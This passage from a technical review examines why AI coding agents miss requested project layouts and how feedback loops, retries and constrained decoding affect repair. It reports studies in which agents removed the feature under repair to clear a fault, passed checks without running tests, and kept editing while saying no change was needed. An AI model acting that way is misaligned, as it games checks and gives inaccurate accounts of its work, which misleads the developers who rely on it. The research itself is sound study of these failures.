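Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the information reaches the model. The harness puts the instruction file in a user message, but the model sees the code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that malicious text hidden in a web page or file can't control the model. That training also gives an outdated line in the instruction file priority over the code.

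The experiment shows that the added sentence caused the reversal. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a model might follow a direct instruction about conflicts regardless of why it had chosen differently before. Following the file was also a reasonable guess, since teams sometimes write down a new convention before they update the old code, and the agents weren't told whether the file or the code was newer. The agents adhered to the file, but their code didn't conform to the project's current conventions.

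A second study, *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026), is closer to project structure because it concerns outdated paths. The researchers found three real instruction files that still gave the old location of code that had moved. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix bugs in those projects with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed. The table shows how many of the 732 runs used the old path.

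| Outdated line | Left in place | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line when their task involved what the line described. They had to run tests after every fix, so they nearly always came across the outdated test command. No task required the file in the third case, and no agent looked for it in the old place. Agents again acted out of habit in the 20 runs where they used an old path after its removal, because they guessed the folder from how the rest of the code was organised.

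Almost every run still fixed the bug. Agents usually found the right location within a few steps, but none of the 732 runs corrected the instruction file, so the next session would have the same problem. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated test command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, but the harness reported the command as successful.

These tasks involved repairing existing code, so they don't show where an agent would put a new file. But the steps for adding a component named the old folder as the place for new code, so an agent that followed them could easily create a file there. A user checking against the current layout would then find the file missing from its proper place.

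### Requirements that never reached the prompt

Some omissions happen because the prompt is incomplete. A model can't reliably produce a layout the user hasn't described, and Eibl and colleagues found that people often leave out things they care about.

In an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, summarised by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents made the preferred coding choice in 100% of decisions when a written standard called for it, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard called for something worse. This is good causal evidence that writing a requirement down can make a large difference, although it concerns how to write code and not where to put it. McMillan's comment is a more extreme case, since no agent would guess such an arbitrary rule. Conventional directory names are easier to guess, so agents will sometimes produce an unstated layout by luck.

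Vague requirements also leave the model to guess. In its advice on instruction files, Microsoft (2026) points out that an instruction like "handle errors appropriately" can't guide any real decision, and recommends naming the exact response for each kind of error. Similarly, "use a clean layered architecture" leaves open whether database code belongs in `repositories/`, `db/` or somewhere else, so a project could satisfy that request and still fail a verifier that expects a specific directory name.

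More detail may also help with the program itself. In the command-line study, average scores fell from 32.7% on small tools to 25.1% on medium ones, then rose to 28.9% on the largest. The largest tools had almost three times as much documentation as the smallest, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made up for some of the difficulty. The tools differed in many other ways, so this is only a correlation.

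Models sometimes respond to an unclear request by asking a question instead of writing code. In McMillan's sessions with Claude Opus 4.7, this happened in 20 of 50 trials (40%) without an instruction file and 18 of 100 trials (18%) with one. Asking is sensible when a user is present to answer, but in an automated run it leaves the entire project missing.

Writing everything down doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study of several agents and models, found that instruction files didn't improve task success and increased costs by over 20%. Agents generally followed the files, and the study concludes that unnecessary requirements made the tasks harder. Microsoft also warns that a complete directory listing soon goes out of date, and an outdated listing could create the conflicts that Xu and Wu studied.

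### Which causes fit the bookmark service?

The same missing directory can have several causes, but some fit the faulty bookmark service better than others.

| Cause | Failures it could explain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Habits from training | Missing `models/`, with the `Bookmark` class and database queries in one file | Suggestive |
| Rewards that ignore layout | Stub in `services/`, forbidden import | Causal for text constraints in small models, untested for layout |
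| Many instructions | Any of the six, but unlikely with only eight constraints | Causal, mostly for text |
| Long sessions | Forbidden imports in later routes, unfinished stubs | Suggestive |
| Conflicting sources | `repository/` instead of `repositories/`, or a file in an old location | Causal for which source agents follow |
| Unstated requirements | `test_bookmarks.py` outside `tests/` | Causal for coding choices |

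The misplaced test file is a borderline case, because the request only implies where test files go. The stub and the forbidden import probably have the same cause, since code that connects the routes directly to the database doesn't need a working service layer. A reward for passing tests would not discourage that shortcut.

A developer could narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time and running each version several times, since the same model can produce different layouts from the same prompt. If `repository/` appears only when an old instruction file is present, that file is probably the cause. If it disappears when the developer splits the work into shorter sessions, session length is a better explanation.

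## Does returning errors to the model repair the structure?

Returning errors to the model usually repairs the structure if the message identifies the broken rule and where the project breaks it. In the experiment closest to project structure, such messages roughly doubled the share of faulty changes that two current models repaired, to 90% or more. But a feedback loop can't fix errors that its verifier doesn't detect, and agents sometimes remove an error by deleting the feature that caused it. For small programs, generating the code again from scratch often works as well as repairing it.

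### One loop on the bookmark service

A *feedback loop* sends a verifier's findings back to the model, which tries again, up to a set limit. For the faulty bookmark service, the strict verifier might send this message:

```
5 of 8 constraints failed
services/      bookmark_service.py contains only stubs
repositories/  missing; found repository/ instead
models/        missing; class Bookmark is in repository/bookmark_repository.py
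tests/         missing; test_bookmarks.py belongs here
imports        routes/bookmarks.py imports BookmarkRepository;
               call a function in services/ instead
```

Suppose the model renames `repository/`, moves the `Bookmark` class into `models/` and moves the test file, but leaves the stub and the forbidden import unfixed. `routes/bookmarks.py` also still uses the old directory name, so the server no longer starts. The harness can detect this only if it reruns every check, including those that passed before. The second message then lists the stub, the import and the crash. The model writes the missing service methods and makes the routes call them, which fixes all three.

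The loop stops when every check passes, but it also needs a stopping rule in case they never do. The simplest is a limit, such as three rounds. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a rule based on progress, in which the loop halts and hands the problem to a person if the number of violations hasn't fallen for three rounds in a row. The same design sends all the structural violations in one message, so the model can address a dozen faults in one round and fix related ones together. For example, repairing either the stub or the forbidden import properly means repairing the other.

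That design keeps model judges out of the loop, because their verdicts can change when the code hasn't. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a case study of a 717,000-line codebase, describes a loop with a model as the verifier. An agent compared the code with a fixed specification, corrected the architectural faults it found, and repeated the process 17 times, making 116 corrections. The first seven cycles produced 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7 and 8 corrections, so the low count in the fifth didn't mean the work was nearly finished. Either the earlier audits had missed the faults found after that or the corrections had created new ones, and the counts don't show which.

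### What the message should say

Instead of the list above, the harness could just repeat the instruction ("Make sure the project follows the requested structure"), which doesn't indicate whether anything is wrong. Or it could report only that the project failed and leave the model to find the faults.

Kjellberg, Fotrousi and Staron (2026) compared these kinds of message in *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns*. They asked 13 models to solve 164 small Java tasks and to write the main class of each solution as a Singleton, a class of which only one object can exist, used for things like a shared database connection. A script checked for a private constructor, a stored object and a public method that returns it. Every strategy allowed up to ten attempts. The averages below come from the paper's results for each model.

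| Message after an attempt | Average share of features present |
|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction | 81% |
| Say that the Singleton is incorrect | 87% |
| Also name the missing features | 90% |
| Also show two correct examples | 87% |

Nine of the 13 models already scored above 90% when the message only repeated the instruction, so better messages could improve their scores only slightly. The weaker models gained much more. DeepSeek Coder v2 scored 34% with a repeated instruction, 55% with yes-or-no feedback, and 80% when the message named what was missing. Adding examples lowered its score to 71% and Gemma 3 4B's from 83% to 41%, perhaps because the longer prompt made the models less likely to stick to the task.

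The abstract recommends yes-or-no feedback, but the detailed results support naming the missing features. No model scored lower with the more specific message, and the average effect on test results was almost the same for both kinds of feedback. The loop never ran the tests, and a loop that checks only structure can accept code that doesn't work. DeepSeek Coder v2 passed 61% of tasks without the Singleton requirement, but 50% when the requirement was added and it received the specific messages. These results cover only structure within a single class, and no message mentioned a directory or an import.

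A message can also include what would be correct. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 50 short text games. In each game, a model wrote a plan of up to four commands and had up to four attempts to win.

| Message after an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own error | 28% won | 16% won |
| Location and rejected command | 36% won | 18% won |
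| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives | 72% won | 58% won |

Most of the improvement came from the alternatives. The same information worked about as well in ordinary prose as in a structured record. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four attempts to eight did not increase the number of wins when the message contained only the original error, so extra attempts may achieve little without new information.

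The file manifest already contains the correct path for a missing directory, so the verifier can include it in the error without extra work. The gain would probably be smaller than in the games, because the bookmark request states the correct paths from the start, whereas a player of a text game has to discover which commands work.

### The arithmetic of a loop

A simple model shows how the verifier and the number of rounds affect the result. Suppose a share *m* of the required items is missing at first. The verifier sees a share *d* of those omissions, and each round repairs a share *r* of the ones it sees. After *k* rounds, the share of items still missing is:

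```
m(1 − d) + m·d·(1 − r)^k
```

The first term is the omissions that the verifier never detects, which more rounds can't reduce. The second is the detected omissions that the model hasn't repaired yet. With *m* = 8%, *d* = 0.9, *r* = 0.7 and *k* = 3, about 1.0% of the items remain missing, including 0.8 percentage points that the verifier never detects. These numbers are illustrative, not experimental results.

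In this example, a better verifier helps more than extra rounds. Doubling the rounds to six only lowers the remainder from 1.0% to 0.8%. Keeping three rounds but raising *d* to 0.99 lowers it to 0.3%.

The formula assumes that repairs never break anything. Suppose instead that each round also breaks 0.5% of the required items, and that the verifier again detects 90% of these new errors.

| Rounds | Still missing if repairs break nothing | Still missing if each round breaks 0.5% |
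|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.9% |

Total damage starts to rise after the fourth round because invisible damage accumulates, even though the model keeps visible damage low. A loop that stops as soon as the checks pass avoids some of this, because it doesn't request repairs when no check has failed.

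Real loops won't follow these curves exactly. Models fix the easy faults first, so *r* tends to fall from round to round, and a model may also repair a fault that isn't on the list.

### How much each round repaired

MultiCodeIF, the benchmark from *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, measures the repair rate. After each failed attempt, the model received its code, the original prompt and the constraint it had broken, but not the line at fault. The columns headed "failures repaired" are calculated from the published scores.

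| Round | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: tasks met | Failures repaired | GPT-4o: tasks met | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | | 62.1% | |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22% | 70.6% | 22% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 18% | 74.2% | 12% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 25% | 77.6% | 13% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 6% | 78.6% | 4% |

A rate of about 20% per round is far below the 70% in the illustration. With *r* = 0.2, three rounds would leave 4.5% of the items missing instead of 1.0%. None of the constraints concerned file layout, and the low rate probably has more to do with the age of the models and the vagueness of some constraints, such as readable code, than with paths. The benchmark's model judge may have lowered the rate further by rejecting code that met the constraints.

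*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) separates the gains by type of feedback. The system gave GPT-4o mini the same 164 Java tasks that Kjellberg and colleagues used, ten times each. It returned compiler errors first, then failures from the example tests, then warnings from a static analysis tool (which inspects code without running it). Finally, it generated more tests and returned their results.

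| Feedback added | Pass@1 afterwards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | |
| Compiler errors | 76.4% | +4.8 |
| Example tests | 79.5% | +3.1 |
| Static analysis | 79.6% | +0.1 |
| Generated tests | 80.9% | +1.3 |

The kinds of feedback applied first had an advantage, since each later stage had fewer faults left to find. The static analysis warnings concerned matters like unused variables, which rarely affect whether a program passes its tests, so the tiny gain from that stage doesn't mean that the model ignored the warnings.

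These results also cast doubt on some of the gains in the Singleton study, where GPT-4o mini passed only 4.3% of the tasks before anyone asked for a Singleton and 68% after the specific messages. Ravi and colleagues measured 71.7% for the same model on the same tasks without feedback. Something about the Singleton study's setup, such as the answer format, therefore probably caused the low starting score, and the apparent improvement is weak evidence of feedback's effect.

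### Imports between layers and missing tests

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested current agents on faults much closer to those in the bookmark service. It planted 31 faults in 25 small changes to ten open-source projects. One fault was a data-layer module that imported a web route, and another was a new command without the test file that the project requires.

Claude Code worked on each change five times with each of three models. In one workflow, the agent had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems on its own. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. It got a second session if findings remained after the first. A run counted as repaired only if every fault was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

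| Model | All faults, alone | All faults, with findings | Architecture rules, alone | Architecture rules, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 5 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 19 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 13 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

The last two columns don't include the compilation check, so they make the results look slightly better than they are. Architecture rules here include layering rules and requirements such as the missing test.

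Current models seem to repair located faults much faster than the MultiCodeIF results suggest. Haiku needed a second session in 33% of runs with findings, Sonnet in 37% and Fable in 14%. The checker therefore had nothing left to report after one session in 63% to 86% of those runs, so the illustrative repair rate of 70% looks reasonable for this kind of fault.

Much of the gain probably came from the agent learning the rule rather than where the code broke it. Only four of the ten projects had instruction files, so an agent that received no findings often had to infer the rules from the code. When the fault was visible in the code, such as a renamed function with outdated calls, the three models each repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without findings. The bookmark request states its import rule explicitly, so returning a violation of that rule would probably produce a smaller gain than the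 table shows.

The two workflows also differed in their instructions and in the extra session. Wynter works for the company that makes the checker. The checker's configuration contained each project's rules, including the types that the planted faults broke. A real project's list of rules would be less complete.

More comments alone don't explain the improvement. When Haiku and Sonnet instead received a general review from GitHub Copilot in its default configuration, their repair rates were 32% and 46%, not significantly different from their rates when working alone. Copilot mostly commented on general code quality and had no dedicated list of the project's rules.

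### Repairs that delete the problem

Deleting the file that contains a forbidden import is sometimes the quickest way to remove the import. In 44 of Wynter's 125 runs, Fable, working alone, removed or emptied a newly added file, or undid a rename that was the purpose of the change. It would have scored 80% instead of 45% if the only criterion had been whether the fault was gone.

Findings about the original faults didn't reliably prevent this. CodeAssure also reports when an agent deletes a file the change had added, and Wynter ran the experiment with and without that check.

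| Model | Feature removed, deletion check off | Feature removed, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

A check for missing files doesn't catch faults inside existing files. In two of the Python changes, the fault was an import from one layer into another that a validator (code that rejects bad input) depended on. In 21 repairs across all the workflows, the agent satisfied the layering rule by deleting the behaviour the change had added and keeping the rest of the file. In the bookmark service, this would mean removing the forbidden import along with the code that deletes bookmarks. The results of the structural checks would improve, and only a test that tries to delete a bookmark would reveal the loss.

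An incomplete error message can also lead to a worse result than no message. One planted fault broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. When Haiku received that report, it fixed only the reported call in four of five runs. Without the report, it fixed all four calls every time. Sonnet and Fable always solved the whole problem by changing the function. For a weaker model, the verifier should therefore list every affected file, and the instructions should ask the model to look for similar faults elsewhere.

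### Repairing or starting again

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reviews the early work on these loops from 2023. Self-Refine had a model criticise and revise its own answers, Reflexion used written reflections to improve later attempts, and Self-Debug returned the results of running the code. In 2024, Huang and colleagues cautioned that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. That objection applies less to the loops here because a verifier supplies such feedback.

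A more lasting objection is that a loop gets several attempts, so comparing it with a single attempt mixes up the value of feedback with the value of trying more than once. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) argued in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* that loops should be compared with independent attempts that use the same amount of compute, with the same tests used to pick one that works.

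On 300 programming problems, repair often failed to beat the same number of fresh attempts, or beat them only narrowly. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, the ratio was 0.97. Replacing GPT-4's own explanations of the faults with a human programmer's raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%.

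Newer studies of small programs give mixed results. Arimbur compared up to five rounds of greedy generation, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, with five fresh attempts using more random sampling.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with fresh attempts | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
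| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair looks more efficient here partly because it stopped at the first success, while the comparison method apparently ran all five fresh attempts every time. The two methods also differed in randomness, which makes it hard to attribute the higher scores to the error messages.

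*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) avoided both problems. Small models got up to eight retries on 378 Python tasks, always with the same randomness, and every method stopped at the first success.

| What the model saw before a retry | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
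| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Fresh attempts worked best for the two smaller models and tied for best with the largest, and they used the fewest tokens for all three. Including the failed program in a retry seems to keep the model's next program close to it. Between 33% and 68% of these retries produced a nearly identical program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Including the old program did less harm for models with better first attempts, so the effect may be negligible for today's strongest models.

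Work on formally verified programs and proofs suggests the same. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing from repair at an equal budget. The strongest models kept improving over repeated rounds, but the equal-budget comparison didn't include them, so it's unclear whether they would gain from repair at an equal budget. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), fresh attempts at mathematical proofs beat repair under most ways of counting the resources used.

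The experiments on structure and design don't meet the objection, as the table shows.

| Study | What the loop repaired | Comparison with fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MultiCodeIF | Constraints on one piece of code | None |
| Kjellberg and colleagues | Features of one class | None, since each retry included the previous code |
| Ravi and colleagues | Small Java programs | Ten single attempts, at unequal cost |
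| Wynter | Imports between layers, required tests and other project rules | None |

Ravi and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, but their baseline rose only from 71.7% with one attempt to 76.2% with ten. The ten attempts may have been nearly identical, because the system's default setting removes most randomness.

Wynter's costs suggest roughly what fresh attempts might achieve. Sonnet cost an average of $0.17 per change with findings and $0.06 alone, so almost three attempts alone would cost the same as one with findings. If three independent attempts each had a 46% chance of success, at least one would succeed 84% of the time, not far below the 90% with findings. The real figure is probably much lower, since attempts at the same difficult change tend to fail together. Picking the successful attempt would also require a good verifier.

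Repair may work better on structure than on small programs, for two reasons. A fresh attempt at the bookmark service discards every correct file to fix one wrong directory name, and could introduce new faults. Structural findings are also unusually specific. Arimbur found that models repaired about 77% of errors that named an undefined variable or function, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program gave the wrong answer. "Found `repository/`, expected `repositories/`" is much more like an undefined-name error than a failed assertion. If the model merges two layers throughout a project, however, the anchoring that Verma observed could become a problem, and starting again might take less work than separating the layers.

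None of the experiments above asked a model to create a full set of requested directories and then gave it a list of the missing paths. Wynter's study provides evidence on cross-file imports and missing test files, but the changes were small and the projects already had their layouts.

### Asking again when nothing is wrong

A loop can also do harm by asking for another repair when the code needs none. In an extreme test of this, *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) gave Codex and Claude Code 60 clean Java codebases and asked for further refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) ten times in a row. The simulated user never said what to change or why, so each request amounted to "try again" without any feedback from a verifier.

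Across five models and 3,000 requests, the agents left the code unchanged only 454 times. Measures of code quality improved mostly after the first request and then levelled off, so one round of changes was often reasonable. After that, the agents mainly added more code and more connections between classes. On the smaller programs, GPT-5.4 later removed an average of 13 classes or methods that it had added.

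Agents changed up to 31 times the original amount of code before they first stopped. The highest figure came from GPT-5.4 on single-file programs of 13 to 229 lines, where a few new methods are large by comparison. On ten student projects of about 1,400 to 2,100 lines, the agents changed the equivalent of 47% to 88% of the original code, depending on the model. These projects had 16 to 34 files each, but the study measured edits to lines, classes and methods and didn't check whether the agents preserved a requested layout.

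An agent that declined to make changes could still resume editing when asked again. Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to decline on the small programs, after about three requests on average, but it changed nearly seven times the original amount of code when the requests continued. Jiang and colleagues also report that it edited the student projects in 72% of the turns in which it said no change was needed. That figure is probably too high, because those turns were identified by a keyword detector, and any false alarm on a turn with edits was counted as a contradiction.

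Jiang and colleagues designed their test to be demanding, and real users rarely ask for the same vague improvement ten times, but even one vague request can cause needless edits. Wynter included five correct changes and asked agents to review them and fix any problems. Working alone, Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs, Sonnet in all 25 and Fable in 20, and Fable removed the feature in the other five. In the workflow with findings, the checker reported nothing to fix and the agents left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. The two setups also used different instructions, so the findings may not fully explain the difference. Still, the safest design is for the harness to end the loop as soon as every check passes, without asking the model whether anything else could be improved.

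## Does a stricter output format guarantee the structure?

A strict output format can guarantee that every required file appears in a finished reply, but not that the files contain useful code or import each other correctly. It also applies to only one reply at a time, while coding agents build a project over many steps. Planning the file tree before writing any code raised test scores in several experiments, but none of them reports how often the finished project had the requested layout.

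### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. *Constrained decoding* blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, and a schema describes the fields a piece of data must contain. The software converts the schema into a grammar before the model starts writing.

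For the bookmark service, a developer could ask for the whole project as one JSON object, with each path as a key and the file's contents as the value. This schema makes seven paths mandatory:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "main.py": {"type": "string"},
    "requirements.txt": {"type": "string"},
    "routes/bookmarks.py": {"type": "string"},
    "services/bookmark_service.py": {"type": "string"},
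    "repositories/bookmark_repository.py": {"type": "string"},
    "models/bookmark.py": {"type": "string"},
    "tests/test_bookmarks.py": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["main.py", "requirements.txt", "routes/bookmarks.py",
    "services/bookmark_service.py", "repositories/bookmark_repository.py",
    "models/bookmark.py", "tests/test_bookmarks.py"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

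The original request names the five directories but not the files inside them, so the developer has to choose those names in advance.

As the model writes, the software tracks its position in the grammar, known as the grammar state. Suppose the model has written the first five files and has just closed the quotation mark after the fifth. Two mandatory keys are still missing, so the object can't end here. If four tokens share all the probability, the step looks like this:

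| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `}` (ends the object) | 50% | No | 0% |
| `,` | 30% | Yes | 75% |
| `,"` | 10% | Yes | 25% |
| `]` | 10% | No | 0% |

The software sets the blocked tokens to zero, which is called masking. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, here 40%, so that they add up to 100% again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this rule in a form equivalent to:

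```
new p(t) = p(t) / Z    if the grammar allows token t
new p(t) = 0           otherwise
Z        = the sum of p(t) over all allowed tokens
```

The software picks a token, updates the grammar state and repeats. Without the mask, the most likely next step was to end the project with no `models/` or `tests/`, but the mask prevents the reply from ending normally until all seven keys are there.

The schema matters because a grammar for JSON alone would accept an empty object. In tests on 100 small data tasks in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), a grammar built from each task's schema gave better results than a general JSON grammar, which did better than using no constraint.

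### What the schema leaves open

This reply satisfies the schema:

```json
{
  "main.py": "",
  "requirements.txt": "",
  "routes/bookmarks.py": "from repositories.bookmark_repository import Bookmark",
  "services/bookmark_service.py": "# TODO",
  "repositories/bookmark_repository.py": "class Bookmark: pass",
  "models/bookmark.py": "",
  "tests/test_bookmarks.py": ""
}
```

The schema forces a model that would have stopped after five files to write something for the other two, but an empty string is enough, so a missing file can become a stub. The schema reliably prevents three of the six failures in the original bookmark service.

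| Failure | Does the schema prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Missing directory | Yes |
| Misplaced file | Yes |
| Wrong name | Yes |
| Merged layers | No, since `models/bookmark.py` must exist but the class can be elsewhere |
| Stub | No |
| Forbidden import | No |

The schema prevents misplaced files only because its last line forbids unlisted paths. That line also forbids useful files that the developer didn't think of, such as a second service or the `__init__.py` files that some Python projects need. Without the line, the model could add those files, but it could also put the real database code in `repository/` and leave the required file empty.

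The guarantee also depends on the reply finishing. If the reply hits its length limit, the JSON is incomplete, and a strict parser will reject the whole project. A plain-text reply with a heading above each file would lose only the files at the end.

Constrained decoding doesn't always produce valid output in practice either. In *STAGE* (2026), which tested models on turning documents into JSON, constrained decoding raised the share of replies that matched the schema by 3.1 percentage points. A model trained on examples of the task matched the schema more often without any constraint, so constrained decoding can't have reached 100%. Possible reasons include truncated replies and schema features that the software doesn't support. Training the same base model on data from JSONSchemaBench, a 2025 benchmark of JSON schemas, lowered schema validity by 6.8 points, so general practice with schemas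 didn't replace training on the task.

### Does putting code in JSON make it worse?

JSON is awkward for storing code because every line break inside a string has to be written as `\n` and every double quotation mark needs a backslash. If the model escapes a line break twice, the saved file contains the characters `\n` instead of a new line. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that this mistake alone leads to pass rates near zero unless the software that extracts the code corrects it.

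Early tests for Aider, a coding assistant that runs in the terminal, compared code returned in JSON with code returned in Markdown, an ordinary text format. JSON led to worse results even when the code arrived intact. Willison (2024) reports the August 2024 results, each an average of five runs, in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*.

| Model | Pass rate, Markdown | Pass rate, JSON |
|---|---|---|
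| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Aider's earlier *GPT code editing benchmarks*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also found that complex output formats made the code worse and that the models followed them less reliably than simpler ones.

Researchers disagreed in 2024 about whether the format itself causes such losses. Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately in JSON than in free text. dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, objected that the comparison was unfair. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) puts the losses reported by Tam and colleagues and two other studies at 10% to 30%.

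*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested the same prompts with and without constrained decoding to separate two possible causes of lower accuracy. Across six open models, requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, while masking tokens lowered it by only 1.6. The table shows how accuracy changed from free text to JSON, averaged over tests of science, mathematics and logic.

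| Model | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +4.7 | +1.5 |

The three newer commercial models showed no loss. For the open models, most of the loss disappeared when the model first solved the problem in free text and then put its answer into the required format. A coding tool could also separate these steps and use an ordinary script for the second, since packing finished files into JSON takes no judgement.

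Nguyen and colleagues similarly show mathematically that masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the prompt stays the same and the answer fits the format. The new probability of a complete answer that fits the format is its old probability divided by the product of the *Z* values from every step, and no *Z* is larger than 1. In the example above, *Z* is 0.4, so each allowed continuation becomes 2.5 times as likely. When they held the prompt and the reasoning fixed on a letter puzzle, constraints raised the scores of six small models by about 3 to 6 points.

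The proof offers limited reassurance for a software project because it counts any answer in the wrong format as wrong, however good its content. It also applies to every reply that fits the schema, so a project full of stubs can become more likely too.

Some combinations of model and constraint still fail badly. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a test of generating data objects, Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt accuracy fell from 92.5% to 35.0% when the software enforced the format. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, but it did well with JSON. Developers should test their specific combination before relying on it.

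JSON can also take more attempts. *LitXBench* (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to extract experiments from scientific papers and write them up either as JSON or as code. The scores differed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but every model needed more attempts with JSON. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 2.2 attempts with JSON and 1.5 with code.

So a stricter format probably reduces recent models' accuracy only slightly. But most of these tests involve short answers or data, while a project in one JSON object may contain thousands of escaped lines.

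Developers can enforce exact file paths without the escaping. *Structural Tag Usage*, from the documentation for the constrained-decoding library XGrammar, describes grammars that mix fixed and free text. A grammar for the bookmark service could require a heading with the exact path before each file and leave the code below it unconstrained.

The marker between files then has to be text that the code won't contain. In *LatentMD* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed every time they had to write a Python description containing triple quotation marks, because those marks ended the description early. Every model in the study produced valid JSON, but that test varied nesting depth and didn't put code inside strings.

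### Restricting the code itself

A schema treats the contents of each file as an arbitrary string. *Type-constrained decoding* applies masking to the code itself. The software tracks which variables and functions exist at each point and what kinds of values they accept, and it blocks tokens that can't lead to a program with consistent types. If the bookmark service class has no `remove` method, the model can't write a call to one.

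This rules out errors that a schema can't detect, but it doesn't enforce the requested structure. A function that returns an empty list can type-check, and so can a route that imports from the database layer. A developer could extend the idea to layers by blocking any import that starts with `repositories` while the model writes a file in `routes/`, although this would still have the usual gaps of an import check.

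Constrained decoding also requires control over how the model picks tokens, and companies that sell access to a model may not give users that control. For the Anthropic and xAI models in Lee and colleagues' study, it was available only for JSON.

### Creating the file tree before the code

A script can create the requested directories without involving the model:

```
mkdir -p routes services repositories models tests
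touch main.py requirements.txt
```

Creating the directories in advance takes less effort than writing a schema and works with any model or harness. But it guarantees the structure only at the start. The model can still leave `models/` empty, create `repository/` beside `repositories/`, or delete a directory later.

A detailed template doesn't ensure that the model fills it in well either. Commit0, a 2024 benchmark, gives models skeletons of 54 Python libraries to complete. According to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), models passed only a small fraction of its tests, even when given complete skeletons and all the tests. Current agents would surely do better.

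Instead of a fixed template, a model can plan the tree for each project. ProjectGen, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, works in three stages:

1. **Architecture.** A model reads the requirements, class diagrams and a design document that includes the project's directory tree. It turns them into a structured list of files, classes and functions.
2. **Skeleton.** A model writes every file with its imports and function names, but with only `pass` in each function.
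3. **Code.** A model fills in the functions, starting with the files that others import.

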